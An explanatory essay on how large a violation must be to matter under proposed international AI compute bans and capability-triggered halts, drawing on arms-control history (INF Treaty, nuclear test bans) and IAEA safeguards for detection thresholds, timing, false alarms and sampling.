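# How large a violation must be to matter under AI bans and capability-triggered halts

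## What makes a violation large enough to matter

Verification is how one party to an agreement judges whether the others are keeping it. In arms control, inspectors count missiles, measure nuclear material and study satellite photographs, and governments then decide whether the findings amount to a breach. Researchers have proposed similar agreements for artificial intelligence, under which countries would limit the size of the AI systems anyone may build, or stop building once a system can do certain dangerous things. As in arms control, inspectors would not be able to find everything.

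Krass (1985), in *Verification*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains why the designers of a monitoring system have to choose what it may miss. Evidence can prove that a party broke an agreement, but no amount of evidence can prove that it complied in every respect, because some violation may have gone unseen. More sensitive monitoring also produces more data to sort and more mistaken suspicions, so inspectors have to limit how sensitive it is.

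Arms controllers have mostly judged whether a violation matters by whether it would change the balance of security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has in the past accepted a treaty as verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. American officials have at different times called this standard "adequate" and "effective" verification. Applied to AI, a *significant violation* is a breach large enough to give the violator an advantage, or create a danger, that the agreement exists to prevent. Smaller breaches still violate the agreement, and some officials have argued that a government that overlooks them loses credibility when it objects to large ones. But a system that must catch every small breach is much harder to build.

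### Three thresholds that need not coincide

Three quantities are easily confused. The *legal threshold* is the level written into the agreement above which the parties must declare an activity or may not carry it on. The *detection threshold* is the smallest violation that inspectors can rely on the system to find. The third is the point at which real danger begins, which depends on facts outside the agreement and which the negotiators may have guessed wrongly. The *safety margin* is the distance between the legal threshold and that point.

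Suppose two countries agree to keep no more than 100 missiles each. Their planners believe that neither could gain anything by cheating until it had 150, so the safety margin is 50. Inspectors can reliably find a secret surplus of 20 or more. A country that hides 10 extra missiles has broken the treaty and may well go undetected, but it has gained nothing. To reach 150, it would first have to pass 120, where the inspectors would have a good chance of stopping it.

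If the inspectors were less capable and could reliably find only a surplus of 80, a country with 160 missiles would have a dangerous force that might go undetected under the same treaty. Either better inspection or a stricter limit would fix this. With a legal threshold of 60, a surplus of 80 makes 140 missiles, so the inspectors would again find the force before it became dangerous. A wider margin between the legal threshold and a dangerous force can therefore partly compensate for less sensitive inspection.

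Harold Brown, the US Secretary of Defense, told the Senate during its hearings on the SALT II missile treaty that the Soviet Union was in a "double bind" because cheating small enough to hide would not matter militarily, and cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time. Brown was claiming that the detection threshold lay below the point of danger. Krass finds that plausible for large missile forces, where a few hidden weapons change little and many are hard to hide. But Brown's claim was about particular weapons, and anyone who makes the same claim about AI has to show that it holds there too.

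### The four parts of a detection requirement

If inspectors can find a surplus of 20 missiles, it also matters how likely they are to find it, how quickly, and how often they make mistaken accusations. *Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment* (Bonin, Uribe and colleagues, 2020) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear material, uses all four quantities: an amount of material, a time limit, a probability of detecting its diversion and a probability of false alarm. People dispute the agency's figures, but they can do so in common terms. Arms control verification elsewhere has mostly lacked such measures.

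**Size.** The same violation can look small or large depending on the comparison. Krass discusses a 1984 proposal by von Hippel and Levi to end the production of nuclear explosives. They would have accepted a monitoring system with a reasonable chance of detecting secret production above 10% of the US stockpile over ten years. That leaves room for 1% a year, which was enough material for at least 1,000 weapons, though it seems a small share. Brown thought a president who defended such an allowance would quite likely find it on the front page of the *New York Times*.

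Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, assumed in 1961 that the importance of a violation depended on its size relative to the arsenal, so ten hidden weapons would matter far more against an arsenal of 50 than against one of 5,000. Krass doubts that governments behave this way. By Wiesner's reasoning, the demand for inspection should have relaxed as arsenals grew after 1961, but it became stricter as suspicion grew too.

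The **detection probability** is the chance that inspectors find a violation of a given size if it occurs. A country worried about its neighbour might want 90%, while a would-be cheat might be deterred by 30% because exposure would do it so much harm. Krass compares these two figures for secret nuclear tests and concludes that there is no objectively right level, because it depends on how hostile the parties are and how much a violator would gain by succeeding. Repeated violations are also more likely to be detected. If a weapons programme needs four tests and each carries an independent 30% chance of discovery, the chance that inspectors catch at least one is 76%. The risk doesn't build up in this way for a violator that has to succeed only once.

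A verification system is also roughly as good as its weakest part because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains, a party that wants to cheat will choose the route on which it is least likely to get caught. If inspectors would detect 95% of violations at declared sites and 40% at secret ones, 40% is the better estimate for the whole system. That estimate doesn't account for a party that spreads several small violations over different routes, which could make the combined risk of discovery higher or lower.

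**Time.** The *detection time* is the longest time that may pass between a violation and its discovery. In the missile example, a country needs 30 more missiles to get from the detection threshold of 120 to the danger point of 150. A country building ten a year would take three years, so annual inspections are frequent enough, but one building ten a month would take only three months, and an annual inspection may come nine months too late.

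A **false alarm** is an indication of a violation where there is none. Even a low false-alarm rate produces many mistakes when innocent activity is common. If one of 1,000 sites is in breach, and a test detects a real breach 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites, inspectors should expect about eleven alarms, roughly ten of them false. Each false alarm does harm, because among parties who already distrust each other, suspicion lingers even after an accusation is disproved.

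A verification system that gives more ambiguous evidence than another may still deter violations better and raise fewer false alarms, as O'Neill (1991) shows with a simple model in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*. Insisting on unambiguous evidence can therefore be a mistake, because the clarity of individual findings is a poor guide to the quality of the system.

Inspectors who want to find smaller violations with the same equipment will generally have to accept more false alarms, a lower detection probability or a longer wait. A detection threshold is therefore almost meaningless without the false alarm rate, the detection probability and the time allowed for detection.

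### Two kinds of AI agreement

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. *Training* adjusts these weights through repeated calculation on data until the model performs well. The unit of calculation is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

A *ban* here means an agreement that forbids AI training above a fixed amount of computation, whatever the resulting model can do. One draft sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP. Advocates of such limits know that computation is a stand-in for danger. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the size of a training run as sometimes a proxy for risk. They would ideally base the rules on a demonstration that a system is safe, but think AI safety is not yet understood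 well enough for that.

The amount of computation needed to reach a dangerous capability also falls as training methods improve, which brings it closer to a fixed legal threshold. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, therefore recommends updating any such threshold. Without updates, the safety margin shrinks and could vanish even if every party obeys the agreement.

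A *triggered halt*, also called a tripwire regime, is an agreement that lets training continue until a model's measured capability reaches a set level, called the *trigger*. Baker gives the example, without endorsing it, of a rule that training should stop if a large model's offensive cyber capabilities reach a certain level on an objective benchmark. Here the safety margin is the distance between the trigger and the level of capability that would be dangerous. Capability is closer to what people fear than the number of arithmetic operations is, but somebody has to measure it correctly, and Scher and Thiergart regard the science of such evaluations as still in its early stages.

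A training run, the model it produces, or a capability of that model can escape notice under these agreements. The training run may take place in an *undeclared facility*, a data centre that a party has not reported to the inspecting body. A *hidden model* is a trained model whose existence or capability its owner has not reported as the agreement requires. The term therefore includes a model that inspectors know about but whose capabilities have not been accurately reported.

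A developer can fail to report a capability without intending to deceive anyone. What a model does in a test depends on *elicitation*, the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out what it can do, and a developer whose elicitation is poor may report too low a level in good faith. Krass's catalogue of treaty violations covers both cases, ranging from deliberate attempts to gain a forbidden capability to breaches through simple negligence. A model past the trigger is about equally dangerous whether or not its developer has noticed.

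### How chips and time add up to a training run

For a ban, the size of a violation follows from a short relation:

run size (FLOP) = number of chips × useful speed per chip (FLOP per second) × time (seconds)

Data centres contain many kinds of chip, so analysts measure their total capacity in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. The useful speed is well below the advertised peak, because chips spend much of a run waiting for data and for each other. All the estimates that follow are based on 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per H100, about 40% of peak.

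At that speed, one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days. That is 29 days on 1,000 chips, just under three days on 10,000, or nine and a half months on 100. Using more chips shortens the run but makes the cluster easier to find. Inspectors would have less than three days to find a 10,000-chip cluster during the run and most of a year to find a 100-chip cluster, though they might not be able to detect one that small at all.

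The chips don't have to be in one building either. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of, say, 5,000 chips each could together carry out one large run. A detection system might reliably find any site above some size and still miss a much larger run spread across smaller sites. The size of the smallest detectable site is also hard to determine. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) makes this point about a figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which rests on a single analysis. One study is enough to show that detection is possible at that scale, but not how much smaller a facility could be and still be found.

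One way to check a declared site is to have it record what its chips did, so that inspectors can see whether enough chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. The 10^24 FLOP run needs about 700,000 chip-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has about 876 million chip-hours in a year, so the forbidden run would use less than a thousandth of them. A ban with a low compute threshold would therefore require extremely accurate records from very large sites.

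### Why the number of illegal models says little

A trained model is a file, and whoever holds it can make unlimited copies at almost no cost. This is the main reason that counting works for weapons but not for AI models. A country that builds one missile too many must build the next from scratch, which gives inspectors another chance to notice, while a country with one illegal model can run as many copies as it can find chips for. The chips still limit how much work the copies can do at once, so computing capacity is worth counting even though the number of models is not.

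The 1984 proposal's allowance of 1% of the stockpile therefore has no obvious counterpart for AI. A single forbidden model among a thousand could be a significant violation if it can do what the agreement exists to prevent. An agreement instead needs a low limit on the size of a run that inspectors might miss, or on how far a model's capability can exceed the trigger before anyone knows.

Copying also makes late discovery worth much less. Inspectors can count surplus missiles and watch their destruction, but if they learn of a model after its training has ended, they would have to find every copy and could never be sure they had. Scher and Thiergart already consider it difficult to monitor all copies of a deployed model, and see most promise in security strong enough to keep the weights from leaving a data centre that inspectors watch closely. That only works if inspectors know about the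 data centre. For a secret run, the time for useful detection ends no later than when the first copy leaves the building.

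## Missile and nuclear test treaties and the cheating they could tolerate

A hidden missile, unlike a copied AI model, becomes less useful in storage. Its parts age, its crews forget how to handle it, and its owner can't test-fire it without exposing it to the other side's radar and satellites. American officials relied heavily on this point when they argued over how much Soviet cheating a treaty could tolerate.

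### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

The argument began with the missile limits that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated in the 1970s, in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). President Nixon called the standard of military significance "adequate" verification. To meet it, the United States relied on "national technical means", the satellites, radars and listening posts that a country can operate without entering the other's territory. In *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dewey (1987) lists the assumptions that made this seem sufficient, including that the mere possibility of detection would deter cheating and that any advantage gained in secret would be too small to matter. Dewey thought the Soviet record had disproved both.

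The Reagan administration changed the word to "effective", which, according to Dewey, meant a stricter test with more on-site inspection. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, went further and demanded the ability to detect any violation. No monitoring system can guarantee that, and the administration didn't apply that standard to its own treaty.

That treaty was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, in which the two countries agreed to give up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The most feared of these was the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* records what Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms control adviser, told the Senate: verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation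 "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". Nitze kept Reagan's adjective, "effective", but his definition was in substance Nixon's standard. Time's *Missiles INF Faces a Final Hurdle* quotes Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, going back to the older word and calling the treaty "adequately verifiable".

In 1992, when the Senate was considering a treaty on long-range missiles, Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition and added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. This requirement partly addresses the worry that a party could commit many small breaches, none of them significant alone.

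None of these definitions settled which violations were significant. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. Dewey cites it as one of the most serious militarily significant violations. Hafemeister, a physicist who examined arms control treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, also considers it a clear-cut violation, but says the radar would have done little to help shoot down American missiles.

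### Fifty hidden missiles

Nitze conceded in January 1988 that the Soviet Union could hide some missiles, but he told senators that it could keep a militarily significant secret force only "at great cost and risk", and that the force would become steadily less reliable (Belcher 1988, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*). In an address the month before, which appears in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, he had explained that the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing.

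Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official, replied that the Soviets might conceal a sizable force of SS-20s and fire them from equipment built for the SS-25, a longer-range missile that remained legal. General Larry Welch, the Air Force chief of staff, answered that missiles nobody could flight-test would become "useless", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Perle Backs Non-Nuclear Cruise Missiles*. Perle's objection weakens part of Nitze's case, since crews could have practised some of their work openly on the SS-25, but the ban on test flights would still have applied to the SS-20.

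The negotiators used the same reasoning to decide how many years inspections would continue. In ADST's *The INF Treaty Part III Crossing the Finish Line* (2016), an official recalls that they chose 13 years because experts expected the missiles to be obsolescent by then.

Nitze is also said to have put the point at which a hidden force would become significant at 50 SS-20s. Belcher's report of the January hearing doesn't include that figure, and the figure is better read as an illustration of the standard than as the result of a calculation. Fifty SS-20s could carry up to 150 warheads. A hidden force of that size would have equaled about 8% of the 654 SS-20s that the Soviet Union eventually destroyed under the treaty. But each side had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads of all kinds, so 150 more would have added less than 1% to the Soviet total.

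The figure is called political because the extra warheads would have damaged the confidence of America's allies more than they would have changed what the Soviet Union could destroy. Nitze accepted that the treaty let the Soviet Union aim long-range missiles at the same targets in Western Europe, though he thought this a waste of expensive weapons. A secret force of 50 would hardly have added to that threat, and there is no way to calculate how many missiles it takes to damage allies' confidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, can tie its "significant quantity" of nuclear material to what a bomb requires. Krass's chapter for SIPRI, *The politics of verification*, describes adequacy as an essentially political or subjective concept, which groups with different interests will interpret in widely different ways.

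An older estimate supports the same conclusion. In 1958 Seymour Melman, who led a study of disarmament inspection at Columbia University, estimated that it would take 200 to 400 hidden missiles to matter. Missiles of that period carried one warhead each, so Melman's range runs from a third more warheads than Nitze's figure to nearly three times as many. Yet both countries had far smaller arsenals in 1958, so if Wiesner was right about proportion, Melman's number should have been lower than Nitze's.

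Wiesner's argument still partly applies to future arms reductions. Hiding 150 warheads would add less than 1% to a legal arsenal of 20,000. If both sides had cut to 300, it would give the cheater 50% more warheads than the other side, perhaps enough to threaten the other side's ability to retaliate. Deep cuts therefore require inspectors to be able to detect smaller violations.

### Whether anyone could have found them

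Before the treaty took effect, American agencies disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Senator Jesse Helms said classified estimates allowed for up to 300 more than the roughly 650 medium-range missiles Moscow had declared. Nitze answered that the Soviet figures were generally within the range of American estimates. But if Helms reported the estimates correctly, the uncertainty was six times the size of the force that supposedly mattered. Dewey explains that it was so large because satellites photographed missile canisters and shelters, not the missiles themselves, and estimates of spare missiles ran from one to five per launcher.

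When senators asked Admiral Crowe whether the Soviet declaration was accurate, he replied that he had neither the evidence nor the conviction to call it inaccurate. *Verification Technologies*, a 1991 Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, notes that such an answer is informative only if we know how likely the United States would have been to find contrary evidence if the declaration had been false. The study shows how to work out that likelihood for a search by aircraft.

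Its example has launchers hidden somewhere in 5 million square miles of Soviet territory. Each flight effectively searches a strip one mile wide and 1,000 miles long, which is 0.02% of the area. The chance that a programme of flights finds at least one launcher is then:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 0.0002 × hidden launchers)^(number of flights)

With 200 flights, this gives an 18% chance of finding a violation of five launchers and an 87% chance of finding a violation of 50, the size the study treats as significant.

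The study then assumes that each undiscovered missile does the United States $500 million of harm, while each one that the United States finds and offsets costs it $200 million. It puts the chance that the Soviets have hidden five launchers at 70%, the chance of 50 at 5% and the chance of none at 25%. Without flights, the expected harm is $1.75 billion from the five-launcher violation and only $1.25 billion from the 50-launcher one, because the smaller violation is so much more likely.

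The 200 flights cost $10 million and reduce the total from $3 billion to about $2.17 billion. Most of the saving comes from the large violation, whose expected cost falls by about half, while the expected cost of the small one falls by about a tenth. Small violations may do more expected harm, but a search of this kind does little to reduce it, which is a better argument for concentrating on large violations than the claim that small ones do no harm.

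The result depends on the chosen probabilities and prices, as noted in the study. It also assumes that finding one launcher leads to finding all the others. That is generous, though a first sighting would prompt a much more intensive search.

### What the INF Treaty caught and missed

The treaty's history suggests that inspectors could find very small discrepancies at declared sites. Hafemeister reviews the six Soviet violations that the US government listed in 1993. In one, two SS-12 missiles remained at a base after they should have been removed. In another, the Soviets refused for ten days to allow X-ray images of missiles leaving a factory at Votkinsk because they objected to American procedures. Hafemeister attributes most of the violations to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure, and considers none of them militarily significant.

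In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23s, a shorter-range missile covered by the INF Treaty. The United States had not known until then that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had such missiles. The Soviet Union had supplied 72 and declared none. It said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect, but the United States concluded that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty. Hafemeister adds that the American negotiators had not asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss West Germany's similar missiles.

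The undeclared SS-23s outnumbered Nitze's 50 missiles, but they were a much smaller threat because each had one warhead and a shorter range. They were also in countries that had not joined the treaty, so their discovery is little evidence of how well a search of Soviet territory would have worked. Still, a system that could detect two misplaced missiles at a declared base had missed 72 elsewhere, so its overall detection threshold was closer to 72 than to two.

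The most serious violation came after the inspections had ended. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) gives the date as May 2001, ten years after the two countries had eliminated the last of the missiles. Russia later developed a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, with a range that the treaty prohibited. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) cites press reports for much of the chronology:

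| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | The United States identifies activities that raise concern |
| Late 2011 | Officials begin to tell members of Congress |
| 2013 | The United States raises the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly accuses Russia of a violation |
| December 2016 | Russia moves one unit with the missile from the test site to another base |

By the reported dates, about six years passed between the first concerns and the public accusation, and almost two and a half more passed before Russia deployed any of the missiles. A later edition of the Congressional Research Service report says that Russia had by then deployed several battalions. The Foreign Service Journal dates American awareness to some time after 2010, which would shorten only the first interval.

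James Mattis, the incoming Secretary of Defense, said in 2017 that Russia's violation endangered allies and American forces but would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". If he was right, the violation fell below Nitze's threshold, and the United States had found it before deployment anyway. The monitoring had worked by the standard of 1988, but it did not save the treaty. Russia denied the violation through years of meetings, and the United States withdrew in August 2019.

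The Foreign Service Journal argues that without on-site inspections the INF Treaty was vulnerable to violation. That is plausible, but inspections might not have prevented Russia's violation. The planners set a 13-year term for inspections because they were thinking of old SS-20s rusting in hiding. Russia instead violated the treaty by building a new missile, and American intelligence noticed the programme without inspectors on the ground.

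### A limit and a total ban on nuclear tests

Missile treaties restrict objects that may sit in one place for years, whereas a nuclear test is over in less than a second and matters because of what the country conducting it learns. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could record underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the two sides discussed sending inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that no technical expert had supplied either number, and interprets both as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept.

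A simple calculation supports that reading. If one of 50 ambiguous tremors in a year were a secret test, and inspectors chose among them at random, three visits would give them a 6% chance of reaching the right site and seven would give them 14%. Good intelligence about which tremors to investigate would help far more than the four extra visits. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal.

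In 1974 they agreed on a limit for underground tests as well. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty allowed explosions of up to 150 kilotons, equal to 150,000 tons of TNT and about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody could hide an ordinary explosion of that size from seismometers. The difficulty was to tell whether it had been 140 kilotons or 200. Analysts estimate the yield from the strength of the seismic waves, using a relation of this form:

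seismic magnitude = a + b × log10(yield in kilotons)

The value of *b* is about 0.75, while *a* depends on the rock. The rock under the American test site in Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk does, so an explosion of the same size produces a larger signal from the Soviet site. Analysts have to subtract the difference, and if they subtract 0.2 units of magnitude too little, a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like one of about 280.

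The US government made a mistake of this kind. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, recalls that six agencies split evenly that year over whether the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. President Reagan broke the tie and accused the Soviet Union of a "likely" violation. In 1988 American scientists measured a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk with a cable buried nearby, which let them calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave instead of from distant tremors. President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990.

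Hafemeister thought that the correction used in 1987 was much too low and that officials had politicised the decision in order to relieve pressure for a complete test ban. He took part in the dispute, but later measurements supported his side. For about three years, the United States maintained a false alarm about the size of explosions that both governments agreed had taken place.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is called a zero-yield ban because it forbids any nuclear explosion, however small. It has never entered into force, but its monitoring network operates. Baker describes about 300 stations that pick up the sound waves and airborne particles from a test, and knows of no major failure. That record is encouraging, but it would not include a test that nobody discovered. The network's designers aimed to detect an ordinary underground explosion of about one kiloton anywhere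 in the world, and in many regions the network can detect smaller ones. In 2006 it recorded North Korea's first test, which most estimates put below one kiloton.

A country could try to stay under this threshold by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, where the air absorbs part of the shock and less energy reaches the rock. American scientists tried this in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, with a device of about 0.4 kilotons, and reduced the seismic signal roughly seventyfold. On the most permissive assumptions, a network that detects one-kiloton explosions could miss a muffled explosion of 70 kilotons.

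The cheater's difficulty is making the cavity. By a common rule of thumb for salt, a one-kiloton test requires a cavity about 50 metres across, and a 70-kiloton test would require one more than 200 metres across, deep underground. The country would have to dig it secretly, dispose of the salt and keep radioactive gas from leaking out. Daley describes how opponents of a test ban stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed the practical obstacles. Both sides were making technical claims, but the science didn't settle how much of the remaining risk a government should accept.

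### Whether one sighting is enough

People often claim that a total ban is easier to verify than a limit, because a single sighting proves a breach. Dewey makes a version of this argument about missiles. Suppose the West believes the Soviet Union has 440 SS-20 launchers when it really has 800. After a 50% cut, the West would expect 220 to remain, but there would be 400. A satellite photograph of one launcher wouldn't reveal the error, since the Soviets could legally have many. If the treaty allowed none, the same photograph would prove a violation without an accurate count. The 1987 dispute over Soviet nuclear tests also could not have arisen under a total test ban, because it concerned only the size of the explosions.

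A total ban also ends the legal testing and training that could keep a secret force in working order. Welch's argument about hidden SS-20s depended on test flights of the missile being illegal. If the treaty had let the Soviet Union keep 100 SS-20s, the Soviets could have tested some openly and trained crews who could also operate the hidden ones.

But one sighting proves a breach only if nothing legal looks the same. The SS-20's launcher and bases closely resembled those of the legal SS-25, so a blurred photograph might have shown either missile. Under a total test ban, earthquakes and mining explosions can similarly be mistaken for nuclear tests.

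A more serious objection is that lowering the legal threshold does not improve the instruments. Any ordinary explosion that broke the 150-kiloton limit was easy to detect. A test of a tenth of a kiloton violates the zero-yield ban, but the monitoring network might miss it in some places. Dewey feared that under a complete ban the Soviet Union would go on testing undetected and improve its weapons while the United States did not. The strength of this objection depends on how much a country can learn from explosions below the detection threshold, and the ban can tolerate them if it learns little.

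A single sighting can prove a violation and also suggest that it is small. In the Office of Technology Assessment's example, if 229 flights find exactly one launcher and the sighting is genuine, the Soviets have certainly cheated. The chance that they have hidden only five launchers is then 92%, and the chance that they have hidden 50 is 8%, because that many flights would probably have found two or more launchers from a force of 50.

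## Nuclear safeguards and the same method applied to AI chips

Since the late 1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has planned its inspections around an estimate of how much nuclear material a country would need to make one bomb. Researchers later used similar reasoning to estimate how many AI chips inspectors would have to examine.

### One bomb's worth of material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA check that none of it has gone into weapons. The standard inspection agreement calls for "timely detection" if a country diverts "significant quantities" but defines neither phrase. An advisory group supplied numbers in 1977. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005), the group described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not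 requirements.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a *significant quantity* as approximately the amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium this is 8 kg. For uranium, the figure counts only the isotope uranium-235. It is 25 kg in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) and 75 kg in less enriched uranium, which a country would have to enrich further before using it in a bomb. These figures allow for what a country would lose while turning the material into metal and shaping the parts.

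The significant quantity is a figure for planning inspections. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that people often wrongly describe it as the least nuclear material anyone needs for a bomb. A skilled designer might need a good deal less.

The time limit comes from the *conversion time*, which is how long a country would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA assumes that the country has already built the workshops, practised with substitute materials, and made and tested every non-nuclear part. The table lists the IAEA's current estimates alongside the detection goals that Cochran quotes from an older edition of the glossary.

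| Diverted material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or chemical compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

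The goals determine how often inspectors should visit. They should check separated plutonium every month and low-enriched uranium every year. The agency may allow longer intervals in a country where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

In the first row of the table, the one-month goal is at least three times the conversion time of 7 to 10 days. A country that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the bomb parts almost three weeks before the next inspection. Cochran finds the conversion estimate realistic because Los Alamos seems to have made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in July 1945, so he finds the one-month goal puzzling.

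Even an alarm within ten days would leave little time to act, because IAEA staff would have to write a report, the agency's board would have to consider it, and the UN Security Council would have to agree on a response. Cochran adds that the agency visits less often than its own goals require, because it is short of money and member countries resist more inspections. For plutonium metal, the agency's deadlines therefore don't meet Nitze's standard of effective verification.

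### Whether eight kilograms is too much

The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg, and Moore attributes the difference to different assumptions about the adversary. Cochran and his colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wanted to cut the IAEA's values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth, which would bring plutonium down to 1 kg.

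Their estimates of the plutonium needed for a bomb depend on the builder's skill and the intended yield. For a 20-kiloton explosion, a country with little technical skill would need about 6 kg and a highly skilled one about 3 kg. The skilled country would need only 1 kg for a one-kiloton explosion. The IAEA's 8 kg is therefore a reasonable allowance for an inexperienced country that wants a bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki and loses some material while making it, but it is far too high for an expert designer who would accept a small explosion.

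The figure for low-enriched uranium has a further problem. Cochran calculates that 375 kg of uranium enriched to just under 20% contains about 75 kg of uranium-235, which counts as one significant quantity. Enriching it further would yield about 80 kg of weapon-grade uranium, or roughly three significant quantities by the IAEA's measure for highly enriched uranium.

Moore says the values stay where they are mainly because of cost. Inspectors have to come often enough that a country can't divert a significant quantity between visits, so cutting the value for plutonium from 8 kg to 4 kg would mean inspecting about twice as often. The IAEA is chronically underfunded, and any change to the values becomes a political dispute among its members. But the cost of inspections doesn't affect how much plutonium a bomb needs. Moore accepts that if a country can divert enough for a weapon without reaching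 the official quantity, the system arguably has a hole, which governments should recognise and keep reassessing.

For some plants, more visits wouldn't be enough. A reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel to recover its plutonium, and inspectors can't count plutonium in a tank of liquid the way they count missiles. Cochran puts the usual discrepancy between a plant's records and its measured stock at 0.5% to 1% of the plutonium that passes through. A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, about 1% of it plutonium, processes about 800 kg of plutonium, so the discrepancy is 4 to 8 kg. Cochran thinks that at a plant ten times larger, a country could take a significant quantity in about a month without detection. The IAEA calls this *protracted* diversion, the removal of small amounts that eventually add up to a significant quantity.

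Computing-time records would have to be considerably more accurate than these plutonium accounts. If the records of a site with 100,000 H100s had the same percentage error as the reprocessing plant's, the unexplained hours could be enough for six to twelve undetected training runs of 10^24 FLOP every year.

### Secret sites beside the inspected ones

Baker found no case in which a country had diverted a significant quantity from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive inspections. South Korea and Yugoslavia reportedly diverted tiny amounts. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq planned to take uranium from an inspected reactor but gave up the plan when coalition bombing destroyed other equipment it needed.

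Iraq nevertheless came close to developing nuclear weapons while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, because much of the work was done elsewhere. Inspectors had concentrated on whether countries' declarations were correct, and repeatedly missed facilities that had not been declared. In response to Iraq, the agency began a reform programme in 1993 that also covered whether declarations were complete, and in 1997 it adopted a model agreement giving inspectors wider access.

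That access is most useful when inspectors know where to go. Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the UN Security Council gave it special powers after the Gulf War. Almost all of these cases involved countries that had not accepted the stronger inspections, so they don't show how well those inspections would work without intelligence tips.

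Deterrence probably explains part of the clean record at declared sites, but a country with an easier secret route to a weapon had little reason to take material that inspectors were measuring. A chip inspection system could produce a similarly clean record while secret data centres operated elsewhere, and finding those is a separate problem.

### How many items to check

Inspectors can't examine everything even at a declared site, so they take a random sample. Suppose a store holds *N* containers, of which *D* are missing or have been swapped for dummies, and inspectors choose *n* containers at random. Any one bad container has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample. The chance that all of them escape is approximately that figure multiplied by itself *D* times. For a 90% chance of finding at least one, the chance that all escape has to be 10%:

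(1 − n/N)^D = 0.1

n = N × (1 − 0.1^(1/D))

If a store has 1,000 containers with 0.4 kg of plutonium in each, a country that wants 8 kg has to empty 20 of them. Inspectors would need to check 109 containers to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the empty ones. If the significant quantity were 4 kg, the country would have to empty only ten, and inspectors would need to check 206. Halving the quantity therefore nearly doubles the inspectors' work at a store like this one, even if they visit no more often. If only one container were emptied, inspectors would have to check 900 to have the same chance of finding it.

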